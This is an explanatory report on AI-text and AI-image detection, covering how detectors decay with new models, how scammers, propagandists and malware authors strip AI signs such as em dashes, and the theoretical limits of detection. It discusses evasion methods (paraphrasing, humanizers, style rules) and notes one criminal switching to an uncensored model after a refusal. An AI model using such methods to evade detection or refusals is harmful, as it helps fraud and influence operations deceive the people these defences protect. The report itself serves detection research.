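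The problem also affects estimates of how common AI writing is. A widely used statistical method, again calibrated on 2010 text, estimated that AI had written 2.3% of the sentences in abstracts from 2010 and 15.1% of those from 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. Changes in subject matter may explain part of the drift, since the abstracts came from the preprint site arXiv, where computer science grew quickly over that decade.

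Test-time adaptation, in which the detector also learns from unlabeled text from the year it is judging, helped with this kind of change as well. The adapted detector recognized 90.2% of human sentences from 2010 and 89.8% from 2020, but it caught less AI text than the ordinary detector did.

Defenders can generate fresh text from a new model within hours, but fresh human text is much harder to get. Ren and colleagues discussed the problem with prominent companies in the field and know of no solution except paying people to write. The buyer must then make sure the writers don't use AI, and paid writing may not resemble what people write for their own purposes. The best commercial products don't seem to need fresh human text urgently yet. Pangram's estimate of AI use in 2025 abstracts was close to the adaptive detector's, while Ren and colleagues' ordinary detectors, trained on 2020 text,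 put the increase more than three times as high.

AI may be changing the human writing that detectors use as a baseline. TechRadar's *AI may be changing the meaning of human writing* describes an analysis of 18,989 abstracts from 2019 to 2026. After late 2022, words associated with AI rose from 1.9 to 14.0 per 10,000 words in computational linguistics but barely changed in mathematics. The analysis comes from the founder of a company that sells a humanizer, who has an interest in making detectors look unreliable. We also can't tell from word counts alone whether models wrote those abstracts or people had picked up the words. Either way, a detector trained on recent "human" abstracts would learn to treat some AI vocabulary as human.

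Nakajima and Mizuno's test keeps human writing constant, since all their human abstracts come from the same ten years. Ren and colleagues also changed only one thing at a time. In real use, AI models and human writing change at the same time, so a detector could become less accurate on both AI and human text at once.

### AI-image detectors

Image detectors have a similar problem, and researchers have tracked them on real posts for longer. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) collected 10,866 AI-generated images that X users had flagged between 2023 and 2025 through Community Notes, the site's crowdsourced fact-checking system. They added an equal number of real photographs posted with misleading captions and ran six detection systems on the images without retraining. The six included RINE and BFree, which are specialized image detectors, and Gemma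 3 and Grok, which are general-purpose models that can judge an image when asked.

| System | AI images caught, early 2023 | AI images caught, late 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RINE | 74.7% | 39.3% |
| BFree | 70.7% | 41.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 82.2% | 62.2% |
| Grok | 61.1% | 45.7% |

The detectors missed more of the newer AI images, while their false-positive rates stayed roughly stable. RINE wrongly flagged about 31% of real photographs over the whole period. By late 2025, it flagged AI images only slightly more often than real ones, and its overall accuracy had fallen to 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

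This decline looks more gradual than the collapses in text detection, probably in part because the images on X in any half-year came from many generators, old and new. Even if a detector failed abruptly on each new generator, its average performance would fall gradually as people switched. Detectors of AI text on a large platform might decline gradually for the same reason. The comparison is loose, though, because the data included only images that someone had noticed and written a note about. The labels are also imperfect, since an automated process produced most of them and agreed with human checks 91% of the time for AI-generated images.

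### Evidence that detectors last longer

Several studies found much less decay. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, had OpenAI models answer two essay questions from the GRE, the graduate school admissions test. A separate detector for each model measured how predictable the essays were to GPT-2. Detectors trained on essays from GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1 or o3-mini also detected essays from the other four models, with AUROCs above 0.8 and often above 0.9. The five models were released over nearly two years.

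But those detectors did poorly on GPT-5 and o4-mini, whose essays resembled each other more than those of the other models. Hao's study, like Nakajima and Mizuno's, finds a break between GPT-5 and earlier models, though it uses a different kind of text and detector. The break is harder to date in light of Hao's results, because OpenAI released o4-mini in April 2025, the same month as GPT-4.1, which belonged with the older models in the PNAS test. Reasoning before answering cannot be the whole explanation, since o1 and o3-mini do that too. A detector trained on essays from all the models detected each of them very well. However, Hao reports only AUROC, with 100 human essays in each test, so detection at a 1% false-positive rate may be much weaker.

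Updates within one model line often change a detector's performance little. *WaveDetect* (2026) compared detectors on texts from *EvoBench*, a benchmark of successive versions of the same models. Across versions of GPT-4o, the AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT shifted by at most 0.07 and that of RADAR by at most 0.03. But the AUROC of an older RoBERTa detector shifted by as much as 0.55 across versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash. Ren and colleagues found that detectors trained on one Gemini model worked better on other Gemini models than on other companies' models.

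The strongest evidence against a drop in detection on unfamiliar models comes from *LLMTrace* (Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues, 2025), a collection of English and Russian text from 38 models. The researchers removed a family of models from a detector's training data, then tested the detector on a model from that family. Detection at a 1% false-positive rate went from 94.1% to 94.7% for DeepSeek when its family was removed, from 85.9% to 84.6% for Mistral and from 93.4% to 93.2% for Llama. Training a detector on many kinds of models seems to help it detect text from others.

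However, the test did not involve a new generation of models, and the detector still trained on other companies' models from the same period. The DeepSeek model was also derived from Alibaba's Qwen, which stayed in the training data. Holding out one company's models is therefore an easier test than holding out all later models. Tolstykh and colleagues also found that their detectors located AI-written passages more accurately in text from newer models, with F1 rising by 0.11 a year. They call this an artifact, because the oldest models in the collection were also the smallest and least represented.

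General-purpose models may hold up better than purpose-built classifiers, but this is hard to tell so far. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to judge whether 200 stories were AI-written. The stories were published or generated after both models' training ended, so the models could not have memorized them, and they did about as well as on older fiction. But the same two models had written the AI prose in that test, so it does not show how well they would recognize prose from later models.

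These results fit a pattern of sudden drops better than one of steady decline. Most model releases barely weaken a broadly trained detector, but a few make it almost useless. A detector's age is therefore a poor guide to whether it still works, and a successful test on last month's models is weak evidence that it will work on the next one. A small test can reveal such a failure. Ren and colleagues needed only 100 abstracts to expose the GPT-5.4 failure, and a platform could run a test of that size on its own kind of messages the day a new model comes out.

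## Are scammers, propagandists and malware authors already removing the signs?

Some of them are, though the public record holds only a handful of confirmed cases. The clearest is in OpenAI's October 2025 report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, which covers accounts the company had banned. One scam network kept em dashes out of its text, either by telling ChatGPT not to use them or, apparently, by deleting them by hand before publishing. People had been discussing the em dash online as a possible sign of AI for months, and OpenAI thinks the scammers knew about that discussion.

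### Two operations and one punctuation mark

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), the case study behind that finding, attributes the requests to operations that probably ran from Cambodia. OpenAI is less sure why the scammers made them. They may have been reacting to the online talk or to earlier bans.

OpenAI describes at least two Cambodian operations and doesn't say which of them removed the dashes. One sent bulk text messages to US phone numbers, inviting people to WhatsApp groups that resembled a real investment firm's. An OpenAI investigator received one of the texts and saw how the groups worked. Anyone who joined found about six accounts chatting about investments, one of them posing as the expert. The scammers had written the whole conversation and translated it from Chinese in a single block, so the supposed strangers shared one style, which deleting dashes does little to disguise.

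Asking a model to drop the dashes may not work either. In one suppression test in *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) measured rates from zero em dashes per 1,000 words for Meta's Llama to 9.1 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. At GPT-4.1's rate, a 100-word message would contain about one. Some models kept using dashes even when explicitly told not to. An operation using Llama would have had none to remove, so a message without dashes is no evidence that anyone tried to hide something.

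OpenAI named another operation in the same report after the em dashes it left in its text. *Operation "Nine–emdash Line"* (2025) describes a covert influence campaign from China, and the name plays on the "nine-dash line" that China draws around most of the South China Sea. The operators used ChatGPT to write English posts criticizing Vietnam and the Philippine president, and Cantonese comments attacking Hong Kong democracy activists. They posted in bulk, mainly on X, but got almost no response, and often the only replies came from the operation's own accounts.

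The network's accounts gave it away more clearly than the dashes did. They had stock photos or default usernames, and they reposted hashtags, images and videos from earlier Chinese operations. Philstar.com, a Philippine news site, independently found part of the network. That part had kept running on X after OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts, so detection by one company had disrupted the operators fairly little.

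### How fast a publicized sign disappears

ChatGPT had been out for 16 months before its overuse of the word "delve" became widely known. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) cites posts on X from March 30 and April 1, 2024, a blog post from March 31 and a Guardian newsletter from April 16. In March and April 2024, researchers also published lists of other words that had become suspiciously common in scientific writing, including "intricate", "pivotal", "realm" and "showcasing".

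Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in the abstracts of about 1.29 million papers posted to arXiv between 2018 and 2024. "Delve" and "showcasing" peaked in the first three months of 2024, and words publicized as signs of ChatGPT began to decline as a group in April. Other words that ChatGPT favors kept becoming more common, including "significant", which Geng and Trotta had pointed out in a paper that April. They suggest that such a common word arouses no suspicion, and that fewer people had read their warning. That paper had 11 citations by early 2025, compared with 87 and 58 for the two papers that listed "intricate".

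Another research group had attributed the decline to a new model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that the drop started too early for that. They seem right about the start of the decline, although a new model could have contributed later. We also can't tell from word counts whether authors deleted the words, told the model to avoid them or chose a different draft. When Geng and Trotta instructed a model to avoid four of the words, it used them less but didn't stop entirely.

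Em dashes, meanwhile, became more common among ordinary authors. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (Czuma, 2026) checked the Discussion sections of 69,632 medical preprints on medRxiv. The share with at least one em dash stayed near 4% through 2023, then rose to 8.0% in 2024 and 20.3% in 2025. It peaked at 23.5% in the third quarter of 2025, when OpenAI was banning scammers who had learned to avoid the dash. In the first four months of 2026 it was 20.9%, about the same as the 2025 average.

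The share of papers containing a dash can stay flat even as more AI users remove dashes, though. If 40% of authors use a model and half of those leave a dash in, 20% of papers contain one, ignoring the few people who always used the dash. If 60% of authors later use a model but only a third of them leave a dash in, the share is still 20%. The fall in "delve" is fairly strong evidence of a change in behavior, because AI use was probably still growing while the word declined.

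The Russian influence operation Stop News provides a third set of dates, for images instead of text. OpenAI first exposed it in October 2024 and noted how many AI-generated images it used. When the operators came back with new accounts, they made far fewer. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, reported in June 2025 that their use of such images had "fallen drastically" since OpenAI and Meta published their findings. The operators still used ChatGPT to write scripts for videos in which an AI-generated newsreader praised Russia.

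| Sign and who was using it | When it became public | Earliest evidence of removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Delve" and similar words in arXiv abstracts | March–April 2024 | April 2024 |
| AI images in Stop News posts | October 2024 | By June 2025 |
| Em dashes in scam messages | Some months before October 2025 | By September 2025 |
| Em dashes in medRxiv Discussion sections | Same online talk, 2025 | None visible by April 2026 |

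The dates in the table are rough. OpenAI says it banned networks of this kind over the previous three months, but not when the scammers first removed the dashes. The table also mixes very different people. Scientists publishing papers aren't adversaries, but many of them have a reputation to protect, and they are the only group here large enough to show a trend.

A sign can also disappear without anyone trying to hide it. Czuma first looked for em dashes in PubMed, the main index of medical papers, and found none. An audit showed that PubMed's processing had left typographic punctuation intact in only about 0.6% of abstracts. A mail system or platform that cleans text this way would remove the dashes before the message reached a detector.

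The em dash has become a poor sign of bad intent. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) found that it also became more common in press releases from members of the US Congress between 2021 and 2025.

### AI marks in malicious code

Code contains a good deal of text that the computer ignores, such as comments, which explain a line to other people, and docstrings, which describe what a whole function does. Programmers also choose names for functions and variables, and write the messages a program prints while it runs. AI models tend to write all of these thoroughly, as in a textbook, but someone writing malware for private use has little reason to.

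Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February and May 2026) and a March 2026 Microsoft post show how analysts use such marks. Microsoft advises defenders to look for unnecessary layers of structure, long generic names that restate the obvious, and related objects with inconsistent names. The table lists the cases in which Google or Microsoft relied on marks in the code.

| Code | Marks that analysts cited | How they worded the judgment |
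| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploit for an unknown flaw (Google, May) | Teaching-style docstrings, an invented severity score, textbook layout | "High confidence" that a model helped find and exploit the flaw |
| CANFAIL malware (Google, May) | Comments stating that blocks of code are unused | The attackers "likely" asked a model for filler |
| LONGSTREAM malware (Google, May) | Large amounts of pointless but coherent code | A model "likely" generated it |
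| COINBAIT phishing kit (Google, February) | Chatty log messages, an elaborate structure | AI tools "likely accelerated" its construction |
| OtterCookie malware (Microsoft, March) | Check-mark and cross emojis, conversational comments | "Consistent with AI-assisted creation" |

Only the first judgment carries a stated level of confidence. Google had found criminals planning a mass attack with a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication, the second login step, on a widely used administration tool. The flaw was a zero-day, meaning the tool's makers did not know about it. Yet the script included a severity score on the standard scale for known flaws. Nobody could have published an official score for an unreported flaw, and an attacker has little reason to make one up. The score therefore seems better evidence of AI authorship than tidy formatting, which a careful human programmer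 might also produce.

The marks suggest that a model wrote the script, but they are weak evidence for Google's other claim, that a model also helped find the flaw. For that, Google's analysts rely on the type of flaw. A developer had written in an exception that contradicted the tool's own security rule. Conventional scanners look for crashes and tend to miss such contradictions, while language models are good at noticing them. But people find logic errors too, so a human could have discovered this one and had a model write the code. Google doesn't believe that the attackers used its own model, Gemini, so its own logs could not have settled the question.

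The strongest evidence that AI helped build COINBAIT, a kit that imitated a cryptocurrency exchange to steal passwords, came from its components rather than its style. The kit used software components from Lovable, an AI service for building websites, and loaded images from Lovable's servers. Google Threat Intelligence Group uses the words "high confidence" about which criminal group was behind some of the activity, not about the use of AI. Nearly all the kit's log messages followed one format, which Google calls a unique fingerprint for this family of code. This kind of fingerprint can link copies of the kit whether a person or an AI wrote it.

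Microsoft's wording is the most cautious, but its analysts had more evidence than the emojis. They had separately observed Coral Sleet, the North Korean group behind the OtterCookie samples, using AI coding tools to write and rewrite its malware, and the marks in the code corroborated this.

Russia-linked attackers used the malware CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM against Ukrainian organizations. Both programs are padded with harmless code to hide the malicious part, and this padding contains signs that AI wrote it. LONGSTREAM checks 32 times whether the computer is on daylight saving time, and comments in CANFAIL describe the filler as filler. The attackers apparently did not go back to remove these signs.

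Some malware has to contain a prompt because it calls an AI model as it runs. HONESTCUE, which downloads further malware, sends Gemini a prompt and runs the code that comes back. PROMPTSPY, which infects Android phones, uses Gemini to choose which parts of the screen to tap. Analysts who find the prompt don't have to judge style. The malware's author can scramble the prompt but can't simply delete it, just as a scammer can't drop the link that a message is meant to deliver.

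Comments are much easier to lose, because turning a program into machine code discards them, though they survive in scripts, which are distributed as readable text. Malware authors also scramble their code for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. The Chinese-speaking phishers in OpenAI's October 2025 report asked ChatGPT to help them rename functions and hide text inside their programs, and a Russian-speaking developer wanted code that would get past antivirus software. Such changes would remove some of the names and messages that analysts treat as signs of AI.

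### Who leaves the signs in, and why

Carelessness explains many of the signs that remain. The same phishers repeatedly asked ChatGPT to adjust an email's tone or swap in regional vocabulary, but left implausible sample contact details in the signatures they sent. Some of the North Korean IT workers Microsoft tracks used slightly altered versions of one AI-generated portrait on résumés for different invented people. A French caption in a Stop News video had a grammatical mistake that was not in ChatGPT's translation, so probably nobody who knew French had checked it.

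Skill seems to matter as well. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026), a post for the security company Cisco Talos, analyzes logs of AI prompts that criminals had left on their own computers. Novices built working malicious tools but could do little to improve them, while skilled attackers got sophisticated results. A person who can't read code won't know which comments would interest an analyst. But anyone, including the people it would catch, can read Wikipedia's list of signs, and removing a known sign takes little skill because a model can do most of the cleaning.

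Whether operators remove a sign probably depends mainly on whether leaving it in hurts them, and usually it doesn't. If a recipient notices the dashes in a scam message and deletes it, the scammer still has thousands of other recipients. Security software mostly doesn't check who wrote a program. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026) reports that ordinary defenses, which watch what a program does when it runs, also catch malware made with AI. McBroom works for Unit 42, the research arm of a company that sells such defenses, but the reasoning holds anyway, because deleting a comment from the code doesn't change what the program does.

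Operators do react to bans and publicity. After WhatsApp banned the fake investment groups, the Cambodian scammers sent messages blaming false reports from a competitor. Stop News cut back on images after two companies wrote about them publicly. These are only two cases, but they suggest that a sign will last longer if defenders use it quietly, to group accounts or rank messages for review, than if they announce it or block messages because of it.

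Scammers may also tolerate AI marks because their own writing could be easier to spot. Google's February edition notes that defenders have long recognized phishing by its poor grammar, awkward phrasing and cultural mistakes, and that attackers can use a language model to largely remove those signs. A scammer who writes poor English gains a lot from fluent text, even if it has a few too many dashes.

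Automation could shift the work of removing the signs from people to AI agents. Google Threat Intelligence Group opened its November 16, 2026 edition by describing attackers' move from basic prompting to autonomous multi-agent systems. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes an earlier campaign in which an attacker gave an AI agent written instructions and stole thousands of credentials in under six hours. If such instructions included a rule about style, the agent would apply it to every message without anyone having to remember it. But if no person read the output, nobody would notice any signs the rule had missed.

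### What a count of visible signs leaves out

OpenAI knew about the missing dashes because the scammers were using its service. A phone company or bank looking at the same messages would have seen one fewer sign of AI, and would have been more likely to classify them as human-written.

This distorts any estimate based on the signs themselves. Suppose 100 scam operations use AI and 60 of them leave an obvious mark. A defender who looks for that mark finds only those 60 and, because all of them have it, may wrongly conclude that scammers don't bother to hide. If half of the 60 clean up their text over the next year, the defender finds 30 and may wrongly conclude that AI scams have halved. The defender couldn't detect either mistake from their own data. For the same reason, the careless operators described above are probably overrepresented in public reports.

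Google's reports contain a possible example. In February and May 2026, its analysts said that propagandists from several countries had used Gemini to help produce articles and other material, but that Google had not identified any of it in the wild. The operators may have edited the material until nobody could recognize it, published it somewhere Google didn't look, or never published it at all. The reports don't give enough information to tell which happened.

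Counts can also be too high. McBroom's team collected 405 malware samples that involved AI, from code that a model had written to programs that merely impersonated an AI brand. Only 12 were found on the computers of the company's customers. About 97% existed only in test environments and on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning. Many were experiments by researchers or tests of security products. Such a collection overstates how much AI malware is attacking people and omits any malware whose authors had removed the evidence of AI.

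Evidence that doesn't depend on style also has gaps. OpenAI sees only people who use its models. The Talos logs cover criminals whose machines researchers could access and who had not deleted the files. After one model refused to help, one of these criminals switched to an uncensored model, which did the job. If that model ran on the criminal's own hardware, no AI company would have a record of what it wrote.

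John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told ITPro that defenders can now assume every attacker uses AI in some capacity. If he is right, an analyst who finds a sign of AI in a piece of malware learns very little about whether the attacker used AI.

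## Can a strong enough detector always tell?

Even the strongest detector cannot always tell. If a model wrote exactly as people do, no detector could separate the two, and the closer a model gets to human writing, the lower the mathematical limit on any detector's accuracy. But that limit applies to one text at a time, and ordinary AI writing in late 2026 is still far from human writing by the measure that sets the limit. The hard cases are honest writers who use AI themselves and models that imitate particular people.

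### The argument that detection must fail

The limit on detection depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between human and AI writing. TV is the largest gap, across all possible groups of texts, between how often people and the model write texts in that group. For example, if the model ends 55% of its messages with a question, people end 45% of theirs that way, and the gap is no larger for any other group, TV is 0.1. TV is 0 if people and the model produce every text equally often and 1 if they never produce the same text.

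Every detector flags some group of texts. Its detection rate minus its false-positive rate is the gap between the share of AI texts and the share of human texts that fall in that group, so it cannot exceed the total variation distance (TV), the largest such gap for any group. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of AI texts flagged and the share of human texts let through. It equals one half plus half of that gap, so it cannot exceed (1 + TV)/2. At a TV of 0.1, the ceiling is 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. At the same TV, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate could catch at most 11% of AI texts.

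Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived the corresponding limit on AUROC, the area under the curve of a detector's detection rate against its false-positive rate across all thresholds. The curve can never rise above the false-positive rate plus TV, so the area under it always excludes a triangle in the top left corner with two sides of length 1 − TV. AUROC is therefore at most 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, or 1/2 + TV − TV²/2. For a TV of 0.1, the best possible AUROC is 0.595. To catch 90% of AI text at 1% false positives, a detector needs a TV of at least 0.89.

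This is proven for any two kinds of writing, but the prediction that detection will fail also assumes that more advanced models come closer to human writing when they mimic it. Sadasivan and colleagues consider this assumption intuitive but very hard to check, because nobody can reliably estimate TV for real text from a limited sample. They offer two small experiments as evidence. In the first, they invented a language with three-word texts so that they could calculate TV exactly, and found that larger models imitated the language more closely. In the second, they compared four sizes of GPT-2 with the web text it was meant to imitate. They sorted the vocabulary into five arbitrary groups and compared only the sequences of groups. The estimated TV shrank as the models grew.

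But GPT-2 was built only to continue web text. Companies train chatbots further to answer helpfully and consistently, and this doesn't necessarily bring their writing closer to that of ordinary people. The assumption is more convincing for another case that Sadasivan and colleagues raise, in which an adversary trains a model to mimic one group of writers.

A detector's failure also doesn't show that TV is small. When Sadasivan and colleagues paraphrased AI text, DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.965 to 0.252. That is far worse than guessing, so reversing its verdicts would have given an AUROC of 0.748. By their formula, an AUROC that high requires a TV of at least 0.29. The paraphrased text was still quite different from human text, but DetectGPT usually rated the human text as more likely to be AI-written.

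### Many texts from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that defenders often have several texts to examine, such as posts from a social media account they suspect is a bot, and that weak evidence from each text adds up.

Suppose an account has posted 1,000 independent messages, all written by either a person or the model. In the example above, a person would end about 450 of them with a question and the model about 550. A defender could flag every account with 500 or more. This rule makes a mistake only if the count is at least 50 away from its expected value. The chance of that is at most exp(−2 × 1,000 × 0.05²) = exp(−5), or about 0.7%, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the chance of such deviations.

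The rule therefore wrongly flags at most 0.7% of human accounts and misses at most 0.7% of AI accounts. Its detection rate minus its false-positive rate is at least 1 − 2exp(−5), or about 0.99, so the TV between whole accounts is at least that large. The TV between single messages is still 0.1. In general, the TV for n independent texts combined is at least 1 − 2exp(−n × TV²/2), where the TV in the formula is for a single text. An account or campaign can therefore be detectable even when no single message is.

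Smaller collections help less. If false positives are held to 1% of human accounts, counting question endings would catch about a third of the AI accounts from 100 messages each and about 86% from 300. The number of texts needed grows inversely with the square of TV, so halving TV quadruples it. If TV were 0.01, the guarantee above would take 100,000 messages. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the same scaling holds for the best possible detector. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection (2023)*, a survey of both results, calls the original conclusion pessimistic because it ignores how many texts a defender has and how long they are.

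The experiments in the reply support the same conclusion, but less precisely. Chakraborty and colleagues generated GPT-2 passages to match news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, then trained a simple classifier on them. Its AUROC was 0.73 when given one passage at a time and 0.97 when given two from the same source. If the scores are normally distributed, a second independent passage should raise the AUROC only to about 0.81, so something else about the paired test may have helped. In another test, paraphrasing lowered detection by about 15%, but longer texts were still easier to detect than short ones.

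### When the texts are not independent

Scam messages are often copies of one another. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their proof to texts that depend on each other, and the number of texts needed for detection rises with the strength of the dependence and the size of each cluster. A standard formula from survey statistics gives an estimate of the effect for 1,000 messages made from 10 templates, with 100 versions of each. If the versions are near-identical, the messages provide about as much evidence as 10 independent ones. If the correlation within each template is only 0.1, they provide about as much as 92. Reusing a template is still a poor way to avoid detection, because a defender can find near-copies without knowing who wrote them.

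A bigger problem is that people differ. The calculation treats a human account as 1,000 draws from human writing in general, but a real account belongs to one person with stable habits. Suppose people end 45% of their messages with a question on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between individuals. About one person in six would then end more than half of their messages that way. The counting rule would flag most of those people, and collecting more messages would make it flag them more reliably, because the extra messages would give a more precise measure of their habits.

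A detector can better tell a model from a person by checking many writing habits at once, since few people share all of a model's habits, or by comparing an account's writing with its own earlier writing. Combining texts can also help. Rivera Soto and colleagues could detect their rewriter, which imitated human writing, from groups of comments but not from single ones.

The defender also has to know which texts belong together. An operation can mix human posts with AI ones or spread its messages over many accounts. At ten messages per account, the counting rule would catch fewer than 1 in 20 AI accounts at a 1% false-positive rate. Shared links, payment details or sign-up records could tie the accounts together, and the defender could then combine the style evidence from all their messages.

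### How far apart human and AI writing are now

TV is at least as large as any detector's detection rate minus its false-positive rate. By this measure, TV is still very large for ordinary AI text. Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors, trained on text from the same model they were judging, typically caught 99.9% of rewritten abstracts at a 1% false-positive rate, so TV for those texts must be at least about 0.99. Ren and colleagues separated single sentences almost perfectly with matching training data, which also suggests a large TV.

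Imitation narrows the gap somewhat. In July 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a test of three commercial detectors on writing by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Three leading models each read five passages by an author and wrote a new piece in the same style. The models also wrote on the same subjects from a plain request of a few words.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain AI text missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
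| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% | 29% |

Epoch AI counted a "mixed" verdict as a miss. Counting it as a detection lowers Pangram's miss rate on imitations to 6%. Pangram missed 48% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's scientific imitations, which were the hardest to detect, but that figure is based on only 33 passages.

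Pangram caught 90% of the imitations without flagging any of the 495 human passages, which implies that TV was still around 0.9. Fine-tuning a model on an author's complete works makes its text much harder to detect than showing it five passages does, since Pangram caught only 3% of the excerpts that Chakrabarty and colleagues produced by fine-tuning. That result doesn't show whether the excerpts nearly matched human writing or merely differed from anything in Pangram's training data. If they only differed from the training data, a detector trained on such excerpts could catch them.

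### Frontier models as detectors

Chatbots used to be poor at telling whether AI wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues reported in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (December 2026) that the best models now match specialized detectors. They gave 72 models from 13 companies the same instructions and one document at a time, without web search or reference texts. All 72 judged a sample of 860 documents, and ten also judged 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, which included essays, news, fiction and peer reviews.

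On the sample, average accuracy in judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 75% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Accuracy correlated closely with a model's general capabilities (0.94), so this kind of detector will probably keep improving without anyone training it for detection. The table gives results on the full collection.

| Detector | Fully AI texts caught | Human texts reworked by AI caught | Human texts wrongly flagged |
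| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.9% | 83.3% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.6% | 82.4% | 0.10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.3% | 81.3% | 0.01% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93.4% | 62.5% | 2.15% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 96.7% | not scored | 0.00% |

Gemini 4 Carbon's 0.01% comes from one mistake in 9,687 English documents. Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on reworked human text because some of it had only trivial changes, which Pangram is designed not to count as AI. One coauthor works at Pangram Labs, but the comparison hardly favors the company, since Pangram cost $376 per 1,000 documents and GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27.

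Because the collections are public, the models' training data may include some of the documents. Desai and colleagues therefore also used 1,000 news articles published after every model's release. Nobody knows for certain who wrote these, so they could only check agreement with Pangram. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 77% of the articles that Pangram labeled AI and 3.4% of those it labeled human. Claude Fable 5.2 flagged 95% and 1.8% of the same groups. The near-perfect scores do not carry over completely to new material, either because the older models miss some recent AI text or because Pangram and the models define AI text differently.

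The models could often identify the company behind an AI text too. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 companies write 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only 20% of texts from the other eight. It did well even on texts from two models released after it. Identifying the exact version was much harder. Claude Fable 5.2 did so for one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

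A verdict naming a large company is weaker evidence than the 98% suggests. Claude Fable 5.2 recognized almost every text from the three big companies, but it was right only 51% of the time when it answered "Anthropic" and 39% of the time when it answered "OpenAI". It attributed nearly all texts by Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, to Anthropic. One explanation is distillation, in which a company trains its model on another model's output and its model picks up the other's style. An investigator who trusted such a verdict might ask Anthropic about an account that never existed, because the scammer had run an open-weight model on a private computer.

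### Prose and ideas

Desai and colleagues asked separately who wrote a document's prose and who came up with its ideas, meaning its claims, its events and how it arranges them. One collection contained 50 AI-generated stories that people had retold in their own words. Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the ideas as AI's in 98% of these stories and correctly judged that people had written the prose in all of them. In a story about a lantern and a firefly, it attributed the ideas to AI because of the stock plot choices and a moral stated outright at the end, and the prose to a person because of its grammatical errors. The other leading models were much less reliable on the ideas, recognizing them as AI's in 80% of the stories at best and 30% at worst, the latter for Gemini 4 Argon.

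The models' explanations refer to features that a word-frequency classifier does not measure. They describe precise facts tied to one situation as signs of human ideas, and remedies that would suit almost any problem as signs of AI ideas. These features should be harder to disguise than wording. A rewriting tool can automatically reword a million messages, but it is supposed to keep their meaning, so the ideas stay the same. To change the ideas, an operation would have to find new, accurate details for each message. But none of these tests measured how much work that would take, and an AI agent that looks up facts about each recipient could reduce it.

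The approach suits propaganda articles and fake reviews better than short scams. The documents in the test averaged 751 words, while a message about an unpaid delivery fee contains a single idea that scammers used long before chatbots. If a criminal supplies the idea and a model writes the message, a detector that judges ideas would be correct to attribute it to a human.

Paraphrasing only partly hid human authors. Frontier models can often name a person from a single unsigned text if they were trained on that person's writing. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite such texts to disguise the author while keeping the meaning. The share of Reddit comments whose author Claude Opus 5.5 could name fell from 16.8% to 10.4%. For scientific papers it fell only from 34.7% to 31.4%, presumably because a paper's subject reveals its authors even after rewording. For private peer reviews it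 fell further, from about 41% to 15%.

That experiment used text written by people, so it did not test whether rewriting helps AI text pass as human, which is what a scammer would want to know. Some of the 24 collections do contain AI text meant to look human, including Epoch AI's imitations, but the headline scores are calculated over both that text and ordinary AI text. The 97% is therefore good evidence about undisguised AI text but weak evidence about humanizer output.

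Reasoning about content can also lead a detector to the wrong answer. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a document must be human-written because it contained a date from before language models existed. Its accuracy on AI-written prose with human ideas was 80% overall but 35% when it relied on that argument. But dates rarely decided the verdict. When Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, the three best models changed no more verdicts than they did when they judged the same texts twice.

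### Human writing that is partly AI

The total variation (TV) distance between purely human and purely AI text matters less as people stop writing without AI. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote 31% of good-quality web text from August 2026. Pangram flagged 770 of the 1,559 recent public peer reviews they sampled as AI-generated. Ren and colleagues warn that it is an open question how well any method, including their own, will work if human and AI writing converge.

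Honest senders' use of AI pushes detection thresholds up. It also limits how many scams a defender can catch by their style, even if human and AI writing never converge. Suppose half of all honest messages come from the same models that scammers use and have the same style as the scams. Any style-based rule that flags 2% of the scams would then also flag 2% of those honest AI messages, which is 1% of all honest messages. At a 1% false-positive rate, the defender can therefore catch at most 2% of scams by their style, even with a perfect detector of AI text. If a fifth of honest messages come from such models, the limit is 5%.

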